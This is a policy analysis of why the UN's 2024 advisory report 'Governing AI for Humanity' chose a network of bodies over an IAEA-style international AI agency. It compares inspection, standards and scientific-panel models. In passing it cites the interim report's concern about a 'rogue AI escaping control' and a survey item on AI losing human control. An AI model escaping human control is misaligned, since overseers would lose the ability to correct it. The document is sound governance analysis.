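# Why the UN's 2024 AI advisory report did not recommend an international AI agency

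## The 2023 calls for a nuclear-style AI agency

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) is the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023 to advise on the international governance of AI. The group's terms of reference raised the possibility of a new international AI agency. Its members considered one but wrote that they "do not currently recommend establishing such an agency". They instead recommended a network of lighter bodies, including a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and a fund, connected by a small office in the UN Secretariat. They also named developments that might justify an agency later.

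The agency they had in mind would have powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement. People often use these words loosely, but the argument about an AI agency depends on the differences between them. Monitoring is collecting information on what a state or company is doing, for example by filming the door of a uranium store day and night. Reporting is the duty to hand over information, such as the number of containers in the store, without which an inspector would have nothing to check. Verification is checking whether something a state or company has declared or promised is true, as when an inspector counts the containers and compares the total with the number the government gave. Enforcement is imposing consequences on whoever breaks an obligation, as when other governments stop trading with a country because it moved uranium out in secret.

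### How the IAEA works

People who called for an international AI agency in 2023 modelled their proposals on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog in Vienna. Governments set it up in 1957, after the first use of atomic weapons and amid alarm about the spread of nuclear technology (Global Issues, *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use*, 2025). It is an autonomous organisation within the UN system and had 178 member states in 2024 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Its founding treaty, the Statute, requires it to spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that the help it gives does not serve any military purpose.

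The Statute allows the IAEA to apply safeguards (declarations, accounting and inspections) only to material and equipment it helped to supply, and to other activities when the states concerned ask for it. The IAEA concluded its first safeguards agreement in 1959, with Canada. The general duty to accept safeguards comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude an agreement with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. By the Advisory Body's count, 182 states have now signed comprehensive safeguards agreements.

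Under a comprehensive agreement, a government first declares its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities. According to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, the IAEA then has both the right and the obligation to verify that the declaration is correct and complete. Inspectors check correctness by visiting the listed sites to see whether the material is there, but to check completeness they have to look for materials and facilities that the government did not declare. States can also sign an Additional Protocol, which allows the IAEA to conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

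The inspectors' work is fairly mundane. A Nuclear Threat Initiative tutorial describes how they study a facility's design, go through its operating records, and return regularly to collect surveillance tapes and check that the seals are unbroken. Remote systems send some of the data to analysts elsewhere. The IAEA's overview of safeguards measures covers environmental sampling and visas. A state accepts the inspectors the IAEA designates and gives them multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Cameras and samples are monitoring in the sense above, but they help check the state's declaration, which is why Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in a study of how safeguards have developed, call safeguards essentially a verification system.

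If the comparison fails, Article XII of the Statute (English text in East Germany's official gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR*, 1974) requires inspectors to report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach "forthwith" and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Of the Board's 35 member governments, 13 hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all IAEA members, elects the other 22 for two years. Each has one vote, and most questions other than the budget need only a simple majority, so no government has a veto on the Board. Because the Board's members are governments, a finding of non-compliance is a political vote as well as a technical judgment.

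The IAEA has little power to punish states. Its Statute lets the General Conference suspend a member's rights and privileges, so Wasil and colleagues slightly overstate the limits when they write that the agency has no authority to take action directly and simply provides information to the Security Council and member states. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, in a chapter on the sanctions behind nuclear safeguards, note that the Statute provides only a few formal measures and that there are practically no others. A US Department of Energy booklet (2021) describes a non-compliance report as a judgment that alerts other countries to a possible undeclared weapons programme. Trade restrictions, asset freezes and military action are matters for the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

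The Board has referred several countries to the Security Council, including Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. The Iranian case shows how the division of labour works in practice. In 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed nuclear work that the government had kept secret, and IAEA inspections followed. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, and between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council adopted several resolutions requiring Iran to cooperate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Sanctions and negotiations led to a deal in 2015, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran at first kept to its terms. In June 2025 the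 IAEA warned that Iran was violating its non-proliferation commitments, and days later Israel began a bombing campaign.

The first public warning about Iran came from outside the IAEA, the Board's finding took another three years, and every consequence after that depended on what governments chose to do. The IAEA was still useful, because without its inspectors nobody could have said in 2018 whether Iran was complying. But an "IAEA for AI", taken literally, would be a body that checks declarations and reports violations, and enforcement would have to come from somewhere else.

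### OpenAI's proposal of May 2023

On 22 May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post about AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. Their three initial ideas for getting through that safely included coordination among the leading developers, perhaps through a joint government project or an agreed annual limit on how fast capabilities grow, and technical research on how to make such a system safe.

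The three authors' remaining idea, and the one people remember, was that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources such as computing power would come under an international authority. That authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed a system, and set how securely they had to keep it. They wrote that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" and gave them some hope that the plan was workable. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries would then implement it. The authority would concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

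The authority OpenAI proposed would have more power than the IAEA, which checks promises that governments have made and has no general power to tell them how many reactors to run. The proposed authority would decide how far a developer could go with its own product. It would also have to deal with companies, whereas the parties to a safeguards agreement are states. The IAEA leaves enforcement to the Security Council, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not explain in their post who would act against a developer that refused an inspection, or against a government that protected that developer.

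The proposal would have required little of OpenAI at the time. OpenAI's post said companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below the threshold without licences or audits, and it judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies. On that reading, the authority would have had nothing on the market to inspect in 2023. The post also argued that stopping the development of superintelligence was unrealistic, because it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even this might not work. This fits awkwardly with the proposal, since an authority that covers every project above a threshold must be able to find them all, including those whose owners want to keep them hidden. The post's answer is that large projects can be detected through the computing power and electricity they use. That may be right, but checking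 that no project has been missed is the harder half of what IAEA inspectors do, and the post claimed only "some hope" that it could be done for AI.

### What Guterres said in June and July

Three weeks later, on 12 June 2023, Guterres held a press briefing about disinformation on digital platforms. In his opening remarks, he said the world must take AI developers' warnings seriously. He discussed an AI agency only in response to a question from Edith Lederer of the Associated Press, who asked whether the UN should use its convening power to start a discussion. According to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he listed his plans, including a new advisory body on AI, then added that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

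Lederer asked him to expand. He replied that creating such an agency depended on the will of Member States, the governments that belong to the UN, and that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat". He liked that the IAEA was a solid institution built on knowledge and that it also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited", but he did not mention inspectors.

Reuters reported this as support for a proposal by AI executives, and The New Arab ran the story under the headline *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. The report included his caveat about Member States and noted that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had also supported the idea. But Guterres did not use the word "watchdog" in either answer, and in his reply to the next question he seemed to have a different plan. He said it was practically impossible to build a fixed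 regulatory framework for something that moves so quickly, because norms that governments set today would probably be out of date tomorrow. He saw a place for binding international law on certain red lines, and gave autonomous weapons as an example. For the rest, he wanted a constant process in which governments, companies, scientists and civil society produced "soft law", meaning norms and codes of conduct that are not legally binding. This is much closer to what the Advisory Body recommended fifteen months later than to the inspections OpenAI had proposed.

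Guterres was more formal on 18 July, when the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In the published text, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls from some Member States for a new UN entity and named as possible models the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) "or" the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), has "and" instead of "or", which might mean he wanted a mixture of the models rather than a choice among them. One conjunction in a speech is weak evidence of that, but neither version singles out the IAEA.

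The three bodies have little in common beyond their connection to the UN. The IAEA sends inspectors to check what individual governments have told it. At ICAO, experts from industry and government write safety and security standards for aviation. National regulators apply these standards, and, as the Advisory Body later described it, countries back them by restricting access to their markets. A plane that leaves New York can therefore land in Geneva without a new safety audit. ICAO also conducts audits, but it does not run compliance from the top down. The IPCC assesses the state of climate science and publishes reports that governments use in their own negotiations. It does not inspect countries or set standards.

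An AI agency modelled on the IPCC would review the research and tell governments what scientists agree on. One modelled on ICAO might write a common safety test for AI models, leave national regulators to run it, and rely on countries to keep out products that had not passed. Only an agency modelled on the IAEA would send international inspectors into data centres to check what had been declared. All three would be "a new UN entity", but a government could welcome the first and find the last unacceptable.

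Guterres's description of the entity's purpose left unclear whether it would verify or enforce compliance. He said it would help countries to maximise the benefits of AI and mitigate its risks, and would "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". This mentions monitoring but not verification or enforcement, though a very broad reading of "governance" could include them. He said more about expertise, because he saw a huge skills gap in governments that a UN entity could help to fill. He also told the Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace. That would make them hard for inspectors to account for, so it was an odd point to stress if he wanted inspections.

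Another speaker that day raised a difficulty that applies to any of the three models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that there were no standards or even best practices for testing the most advanced systems for misuse or safety. He argued that sensible regulation would start with the ability to evaluate an AI system for a given capability or flaw, and that an approach that started with grand policy ideas and no measurements to support them would fail. Clark was not arguing against an agency, but in July 2023 an agency's inspectors would have had no agreed test to run.

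### The Advisory Body and its terms of reference

Guterres could create only an advisory group on his own authority. He launched it on 26 October 2023, for twelve months. He chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity, so none of them could commit an employer or a state to anything. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. The other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had briefed the Security Council alongside Clark in July.

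Guterres did not mention an agency at the launch, though the June headlines might have led readers to expect one. In his prepared remarks, *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, he asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year in three areas: international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and the use of AI for the UN's development goals. He did not go into what he called "doomsday scenarios" and spoke instead about misinformation, surveillance, and the concentration of expertise in a few companies and countries.

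The idea of a new international agency to govern AI appears in the Advisory Body's terms of reference, which it printed as an annex to its final report. The terms call for two reports, the second of which, due by 31 August 2024, "may provide detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines" for such an agency. This wording covers what an agency would do, what it would look like and when it would start, but not whether there should be one. Still, "may" allowed the members to design an agency but did not require it, and in the final report they treated the matter as open, writing that their terms "included considering" the issue.

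Other parts of the same document weigh against a powerful new institution. The Advisory Body had to avoid duplicating existing forums and use existing UN entities where it could. It also had to "fully respect current UN structures", along with the prerogatives of nations, regions and industry in governing AI. An authority with the right to inspect a company's models and limit their deployment, as OpenAI had described, would be hard to reconcile with industry's prerogatives. The terms did not rule out such an authority, but its opponents could cite them.

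Whether to recommend an agency was a question for the second report. The members had a little over nine weeks to produce the first, a high-level analysis of the options for international governance due by 31 December 2023.

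## From a list of functions to a recommended network

The UN AI Advisory Body's first report, *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), appeared on 21 December, ten days early and eight weeks after Guterres launched the group. The members took no position on an AI agency. They asked what international work governing AI would require, and left the choice of who should do it to the final report.

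They called this "a form follows function approach", meaning that they would decide what work was needed before choosing an institution to do it. If governments mainly lack a reliable account of what AI systems can do, a panel of scientists may be enough, but if they need somebody to check declarations, the case for an agency is stronger. The 2023 proposals had mostly started with existing institutions. OpenAI began with the IAEA, and Guterres began with a short list of organisations.

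The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI included a box on the lessons of older institutions in its final report. There it advised against dwelling on which of those institutions AI governance should resemble, and wrote that "we should look instead at which governance functions are needed".

The UN AI Advisory Body had not been entirely neutral about institutional form in December 2023, though. Its interim report assigned new coordination and supervisory functions to "a new organizational structure", then said in the next sentence that new and existing institutions could form "nodes in a network". The headline of its press release mentioned tasks for "a potential institution on AI governance" (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023). Governments that wanted an agency and those that wanted a loose network could both have taken encouragement from this.

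### The seven functions

The members drew up their list by surveying research on AI governance and looking for gaps in nine existing efforts, including the EU's AI Act, China's rules for AI services and President Biden's executive order on AI. The list has seven functions, which a table in the interim report breaks into fifteen smaller tasks, with an estimate of how long each would take to set up.

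The members arranged the seven functions by "institutional hardness". The law professor David Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, noted that they did not define the term. He took it to mean a progression from soft law to hard law, starting with assessment and ending with compliance. He also noted that the members did not say which functions they thought advisable at that point.

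The softest function is horizon-scanning, or watching where the technology is going and establishing what scientists agree on. The UN AI Advisory Body had in mind an expert-led process like the IPCC's, with reports every six months or so and arrangements for companies to share information. Its members thought this would take six to twelve months to set up. One task, rating "existing and upcoming AI models" on a scale from untenable to little or no risk, is harder than the function's ranking suggests, because somebody would have to examine a company's model before its release and no company had an international duty to allow that.

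The next function is interoperability, which means making different countries' rules work together and keeping them in line with international norms such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The members proposed a Global AI Governance Framework that governments would endorse at the UN, and thought it might need an international agreement. Kaye was unconvinced by their reasoning. They had identified the concentration of power in a few companies and countries as a central problem, and he asked why compatible rules would solve it. A country might have good reasons to keep its own approach to data protection, and he wondered what harmonisation offered apart from predictability for multinational corporations.

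The members then listed the harmonisation of standards and of frameworks for safety and risk management. They suggested connecting the new national AI safety institutes so that they did not develop competing tests. Next they listed help with developing and using AI across borders, including arrangements for testing a system in several countries and liability rules for any harm it causes. Above that on the scale, they put international collaboration on data, computing power and talent, to give researchers and entrepreneurs in poorer countries the means to build their own systems. They gave most of the tasks in this middle part of the scale twelve to twenty-four months.

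Hardness seems to depend partly on how much money or authority governments would have to commit. The members ranked sharing computers with a university in Nairobi as harder than agreeing on a safety standard, even though sharing computers is no more legally binding, so the soft-law reading doesn't fit this part of the scale very well.

The two hardest functions are closest to the work of an agency. The first is monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses. The members worried that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain and help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure, and they wrote that they could not rule out a "rogue AI escaping control". They concluded that capabilities "must be created at a global level" to monitor, report and respond rapidly. The second is compliance and accountability. They were more tentative about this, writing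 only that they could not rule out a need for legally binding norms and enforcement.

These functions also had the longest timetable. The members allowed 24 to 36 months for negotiating norms, and 36 months each for enforcement, emergency response (including "off-switches"), and monitoring and verification. The enforcement they described was fairly mild, consisting of mutual reassurance schemes, information-sharing, dispute resolution and liability rules, with no mention of sanctions. The members gave no start date. Counted from the interim report's publication, 36 months would end in December 2026.

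### The seven recommendations

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI spent the first half of 2024 consulting. It received more than 250 written submissions and discussed particular subjects with over 500 experts. According to the body, the feedback largely confirmed that the world needed these functions, and people asked for more on the governance of data. Respondents were less supportive of the harder functions, for reasons that the members later gave for not recommending an agency.

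In written feedback to the UN AI Advisory Body, the US government called proposals for new panels, funds or other mechanisms premature and favoured strengthening existing UN institutions. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization could consider how AI might improve food security, and the World Meteorological Organization could look at its effects on weather forecasting. This too is an argument from function to form. It is reasonable up to a point, since using AI to predict a harvest has little in common with using it to predict a storm. But it leaves out problems that no existing organisation is responsible for handling, such as a general-purpose model that people can use for both cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns.

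The members did not take the American advice. In September 2024 they made seven recommendations, all for something new:

1. An international scientific panel would do the horizon-scanning. Its volunteer experts would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged.
2. A policy dialogue, meeting twice a year, would help governments to make their rules compatible and give them a place to share incidents voluntarily. It would be open to all Member States, whereas 118 countries belonged to none of the seven prominent non-UN initiatives that the members examined.
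3. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards and identify missing ones. The main standards organisations had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, but terms such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definitions.
4. A capacity development network would connect training centres around the world, so that officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs could get expertise, data and computing power.
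5. A global fund for AI would help pay for this in countries that could not afford it. The members put the need at roughly $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind.
6. A global AI data framework would set out common principles and model agreements for the data that developers use to train AI. This answered the requests for more on data governance.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

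The members described the office as the "glue" that would hold the rest together. A panel, a dialogue and a standards exchange would each need people to book rooms, recruit experts and circulate papers, and one small office could do this for less than several organisations working separately. It would report to the Secretary-General so that no single part of the UN system owned it, and it would borrow some of its staff from UN agencies. It would also try to get the UN to speak "with one voice" on AI. That was ambitious, because 44 UN entities had answered a survey on their AI governance work that February and reported 50 documents between them.

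In its first year, the office would help to set up the panel and the standards exchange. It would also draft plans for the fund, aiming to finance the first projects within six months of the fund's creation. An early topic for the policy dialogue would be how countries define unacceptable levels of AI risk. The members wrote that they had kept in mind what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, and they wanted the office to know when to lead and when to "step aside". Its mandate would not let it demand documents from companies or inspect governments' claims, so its influence would come from knowing what others were doing and connecting them.

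The table compares these proposals with the seven original functions. The match is approximate because the members organised their recommendations around gaps in representation, coordination and implementation rather than function by function.

| Function, from soft to hard | Estimated set-up time (2023) | What the members recommended (2024) | Work left without a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-scanning and scientific consensus | 6–12 months | Scientific panel | Rating individual AI models |
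| Interoperability and alignment with norms | 6–24 months | Policy dialogue, AI office | Negotiating a common framework |
| Standards, safety and risk management | 12–24 months | Standards exchange | None |
| Development and use across borders | 12–24 months | Data framework and capacity network, in part | Liability rules |
| Collaboration on data, computing power and talent | 12–24 months | Capacity network, global fund, data framework | None |
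| Risk monitoring, incident reporting and emergency response | 36 months | Voluntary incident-sharing in the dialogue, extra reports from the panel | Monitoring AI systems, compulsory reporting, emergency response |
| Norms, compliance and accountability | 24–36 months | Discussion in the dialogue | Verification, enforcement |

The recommended network covers almost all of the softer functions. For the harder ones, it would give governments a forum and reports, but no body would be responsible for checking claims or acting on breaches.

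### An incident under the network and under an agency

The difference is clearer in a hypothetical case where a company in country A sells AI software that balances electricity grids. After an update, the software causes blackouts in countries B and C, and their regulators can't work out why. The company has test records that would explain the failure, and the regulator in country A has seen some of them.

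Under the network, country A could share what it knows at the policy dialogue, but it wouldn't have to. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended the dialogue partly for incidents like this one, which exceed what a state's own agencies can handle. If country A said nothing, countries B and C could raise the matter themselves. They might have to wait for the meeting on risks, since the body suggested that one of the two yearly meetings could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. The company might attend but decline to answer questions.

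The scientific panel could write an extra report on AI in electricity grids. Its experts might not do their own research, so they would depend on published evidence and whatever the company or the governments chose to give them. The standards exchange might find that no standard existed for testing this kind of software. Other countries with similar grids could then change how they test updates, which might prevent another blackout. But nobody would decide whether the company or country A had done anything wrong, because neither had made an international commitment that it could have violated.

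An agency would need a treaty first. Suppose countries A, B and C had joined one that required them to report serious AI incidents within three days and to make sure companies tested grid software to an agreed standard. Country A would have to report the failure. The agency's investigators would ask for the company's records, visit its offices and compare what they found with what the government had declared. They might discover that the company had skipped a test and that the regulator had approved the update anyway. If the agency worked like the IAEA, a board of governments would then vote on whether country A had breached the treaty, and other countries would decide how to respond. The members listed both investigating incidents and reporting serious breaches among the functions of a possible future agency.

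Countries B and C would be better off with the agency, since they would have a right to an answer. But country A would have to let foreign investigators into one of its companies, and a government that fears being found in breach has a reason to hide an incident it might have mentioned in a friendlier setting. If country A had never joined the treaty, countries B and C would be back to relying on the policy dialogue.

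### Why several institutions might suit AI better than one

In the final report, the members pictured the AI office as part of a "regime complex", an academic term for a set of overlapping institutions with no single head. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from an American think tank, makes the fullest case for governing AI this way. It came out in March, between the Advisory Body's two reports, and cites the interim report as a sign that the search for a single institution had faded.

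Climate change is the paper's main example. Governments have negotiated a framework convention on climate change and a separate protocol on the ozone layer. The IPCC assesses the science, the Green Climate Fund finances projects, the development banks run their own programmes, and nearly a hundred large cities cooperate through the C40 network. None of these bodies has authority over all the others. The arrangement is untidy, but each part can work without waiting for the rest.

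The Carnegie Endowment argued that AI needs the same division of labour because governments have to make progress on very different problems at once. Explaining the science to policymakers, widening access to the technology and regulating its military use require different expertise and different participants. Every country has an interest in the science, but only a small group with similar values may be able to agree on demanding standards, and some bodies need companies as full members. A regime complex can also start work before there is a treaty, and Carnegie judged that treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Governments can begin with declarations and voluntary norms, and turn some of them into law later.

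A network fits most of what the Advisory Body recommended. The scientific panel needs researchers who are free to disagree with governments, the fund needs donors, and the standards exchange needs engineers from organisations that already write standards. There is little reason to expect that putting them all under one director would improve results.

The paper also describes the disadvantages. With nobody in charge, institutions can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and governments become harder to hold to account. Governments can also take an issue to whichever body is likely to give them the answer they want, which is called "forum shopping", or set up a rival body. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreements among the major powers have badly fragmented its governance. The AI office might help with duplication and gaps, since its staff could see that two bodies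 were doing the same work and tell them. It could do little about forum shopping or rival bodies, because the United States and China would not need its permission to set up separate ones.

The argument makes a good case that one body should not do everything, but it does not rule out an agency with a narrower job, which could be one institution in a regime complex. The IAEA already works alongside other bodies, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 countries that voluntarily control their exports of nuclear materials and technology. The Carnegie Endowment paper also treats monitoring and verification as necessary parts of an effective system for AI, although it does not expect anything as strict as nuclear safeguards soon. It suggests starting with self-reporting and peer review, like the process in which UN members examine each other's human rights records. The Advisory Body had mentioned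 that process in its interim report, but none of its seven recommendations in September 2024 sets up even a peer review of this kind.

### The functions without a body

The two hardest functions ended up without an institutional form, which is odd if form follows function. The UN AI Advisory Body had written that an international regime should carry out "at least" all seven functions, and the feedback had largely confirmed the list. Some respondents went further and asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". In February 2024, Kaye had wondered whether the members would take their insights to their logical conclusions or "hesitate" when powerful governments and companies resisted. In the conclusion of the final report, the members admitted that "sometimes we hesitated" between what seemed feasible and something more ambitious. They wrote that they had resolved to do both, but on the two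 hardest functions they settled for what seemed feasible.

The reply is that a list of functions can show which ones the world needs, but not whether it needs them now or whether anyone can build them. In 2024 there was no global AI treaty with commitments an inspector could check, so a verification body set up that autumn would have had nothing to verify. That is why the interim timetable had put verification last.

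The members also made some preparations for harder functions. They wrote that safety standards, once formalised, "could serve as the basis for monitoring and verification by an eventual agency". In a footnote, they suggested that the policy dialogue could debate tougher rules, such as a ban on developing AI systems that nobody can control. On this view, governments would use the network to decide what to promise, and another body could later check whether they had complied.

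This reply is convincing for verification and enforcement, which do have to wait for obligations, but much weaker for emergency response. Governments don't need a treaty to run a 24-hour phone line, keep a list of engineers who can help, or rehearse their response to an AI system causing blackouts in three countries. In December 2023 the members had written that the world "must" have the capability to respond rapidly. Nine months later, their recommendations came closest to this in hoping that regular meetings would create "communication lines for times of crisis". They listed the coordination of emergency responses as a function for a possible agency, so this fairly modest job would have to wait for the most controversial institution.

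The interim report also estimated that the hard functions would take 36 months, but the final report's discussion of an agency gave no dates, only conditions that might justify starting work on one. If the original estimate was roughly right, those conditions would have to appear about three years before anyone needed the inspectors.

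## The reasons the report gave for not recommending an agency

The members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI explained their decision against an agency in three short paragraphs of the final report. They gave five reasons:

1. The case for an agency that could demand reports, monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far".
2. Member States had not yet shown much appetite for an expensive new organisation.
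3. The members wanted something the UN could realistically achieve within a year, given its shortcomings.
4. Building international institutions on a larger scale is difficult in practice.
5. The members had concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science".

Only the first reason is about whether an agency would be useful. The next three are about politics, time and the UN's abilities, and would apply however strong the argument for an agency was. The last is a decision about what to study.

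The members gave the first two reasons in one sentence and wrote that both had become clear during their consultations. Readers could easily mistake the lack of political support for a flaw in the argument for an agency. But governments may be unwilling to create an agency even if one is urgently needed.

### Who was supposed to make the case

The claim that the case "has not been made" could mean that the members had heard arguments for an agency and found them weak, or that nobody had brought them a proper argument. Their summary of the feedback on the interim report gives two objections to the harder functions, without saying who raised them. One was that governments would have to take on treaty obligations first. The other was that nobody had yet made the case for such institutions "in governing AI as a technology".

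The words "as a technology" leave room for strict rules on particular uses of AI, and the members supported some. They urged governments to act on calls to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. So their doubts seem to have been about a single inspectorate for a technology with so many uses, rather than about binding law in general.

The objection about treaties is reasonable, because inspectors need promises to check, but an agency and the obligations it checks can develop together. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the general duty to accept its safeguards dates from 1968, so governments made most of the promises it now verifies after they had created it. The IAEA did have a founding treaty, however, and it could offer help with nuclear energy in return for inspections. An AI agency might have nothing as attractive to offer.

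The members could have done some of the work of making the case for an agency themselves. Their terms of reference had invited them to design one. In April 2024 two civil-society groups, GPD and ECNL (2024), pointed out that the interim report did not analyse how well existing governance models would work for AI, or how they would affect human rights. The groups examined seventeen models to help the members fill the gap. Five months later, the members wrote that the case had not been made. They had only one year and a small secretariat, though, and seven other proposals to write.

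The one-year limit in the third reason would have ruled out any agency, because no treaty organisation could have opened that quickly. The interim report had allowed 36 months for verification and enforcement. The limit is a sensible way to choose what to set up first, but it doesn't help decide whether to start on something slower.

The members made a stronger case about the practical difficulties. They described a mismatch between the private companies that dominate AI and an international system made up of states. They also noted that governments see AI as a source of power and prosperity at a time of intense geopolitical competition, and warned that suspicion between countries could hinder collective action. These problems would affect an agency more than a scientific panel, because governments have more to fear from inspections than from reviews of published research.

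### What the consultations covered

The members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI based their first two reasons on what they had heard in 2024. More than 500 experts took part in 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects, and over 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent more than 250 written submissions. The members also attended more than 40 meetings and conferences around the world, held over a hundred virtual discussions, and met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. The totals vary a little between documents; the UN library's catalogue entry for the final report lists more than 50 consultation sessions and over 2,000 participants.

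An annex to the report lists 19 deep-dive sessions between 29 March and 24 May. Three were on peace and security, two on agriculture and two on technical standards. Others covered children, education, gender, health, faith, the future of work and the environment. No session title mentioned an international agency or the loss of human control over AI. Both subjects may have come up in the sessions on peace and security, or in the one on open-source AI and the direction of the technology, but no session was an obvious place to argue for an agency.

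The list of meetings has a similar limitation. It has 47 entries, including the World Economic Forum in Davos, the Mobile World Congress, a visit to Silicon Valley, and events in Moscow, Riyadh and Macau. Three entries are presentations or updates to Member States. The advisory body's members would have heard a wide range of opinions, but events such as a telecoms conference are poorly suited to finding out whether governments would accept inspections.

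Some of the written feedback called for a stronger institution. The request for a new entity with "muscle and teeth" appears in a passage about international organisations and civil-society groups, and the members said only that "some" had made it. In the same summary, governments asked for rules on data and a clearer definition of the public interest, while companies wanted clear policies and competitive markets. None of this shows that governments had considered an agency and rejected it.

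### The risk survey of May 2024

The most systematic evidence comes from a survey that the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran for the members from 13 to 25 May 2024. His office received answers from 348 AI experts in 68 countries. The sample was not random, because the office invited people from its own contacts and the members' contacts. But it was well balanced by region, with 175 respondents from the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, and 173 from everywhere else.

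Of the respondents, 74 per cent expected technical progress to speed up over the following 18 months, and 89 per cent expected the adoption of AI to speed up. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in that time. Respondents who had experience of training or developing AI systems were about as concerned overall as those who did not.

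The experts then rated fourteen kinds of harm. The table gives the share who were concerned or very concerned about each.

| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from the control and ownership of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
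| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| States' use of AI against individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Human rights violations | 61% |
| Companies' use of AI in ways that harm customers | 61% |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields such as medicine | 58% |
| Environmental harm | 55% |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 54% |
| Harm to workers | 52% |
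| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems, such as a flash crash | 38% |

Loss of control ranked second to last, although it is one of the main risks behind calls for an IAEA for AI. Inspecting data centres and counting chips could do little about most of the harms near the top, such as disinformation and unequal ownership of AI companies. Given these priorities, a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a fund look like a better use of the UN's time.

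I don't think the ranking is a strong argument against an agency, however. The experts were answering about the 18 months to November 2025. If an agency takes three years to build, their expectations for 2027 and later matter more, and they were not asked about those or about what kind of institution they wanted. And the 42 per cent who were worried about AI systems acting in unintended ways within those 18 months is a low figure only compared with the rest of the table.

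On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents in the Western group gave loss of control an average of 2.95, their lowest score for any harm. Respondents from other regions gave it 3.28. This gap was one of the largest in the survey, and it suggests that the worry is not limited to rich Western countries.

The survey is also relevant to the decision to concentrate on the near term. The members had spoken to people who expected "boundless opportunities" and to others who feared extinction, and wrote that they did not know what would happen. Keeping to risks they could study was a cautious response. But in their proposal for the AI office, they wrote that there was "a high probability of technical breakthroughs" that would dramatically change AI. If AI is likely to change that much, there is good reason to start early on anything that takes years to build.

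### Which governments had no appetite

Governments' lack of interest in an agency was probably the most important reason in practice, because only Member States can create a UN agency. It is also the hardest reason to check, because the members gave no count of states for or against an agency, either where they made the claim or in their annexes on the consultations. They did give a figure for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, which 120 Member States supported.

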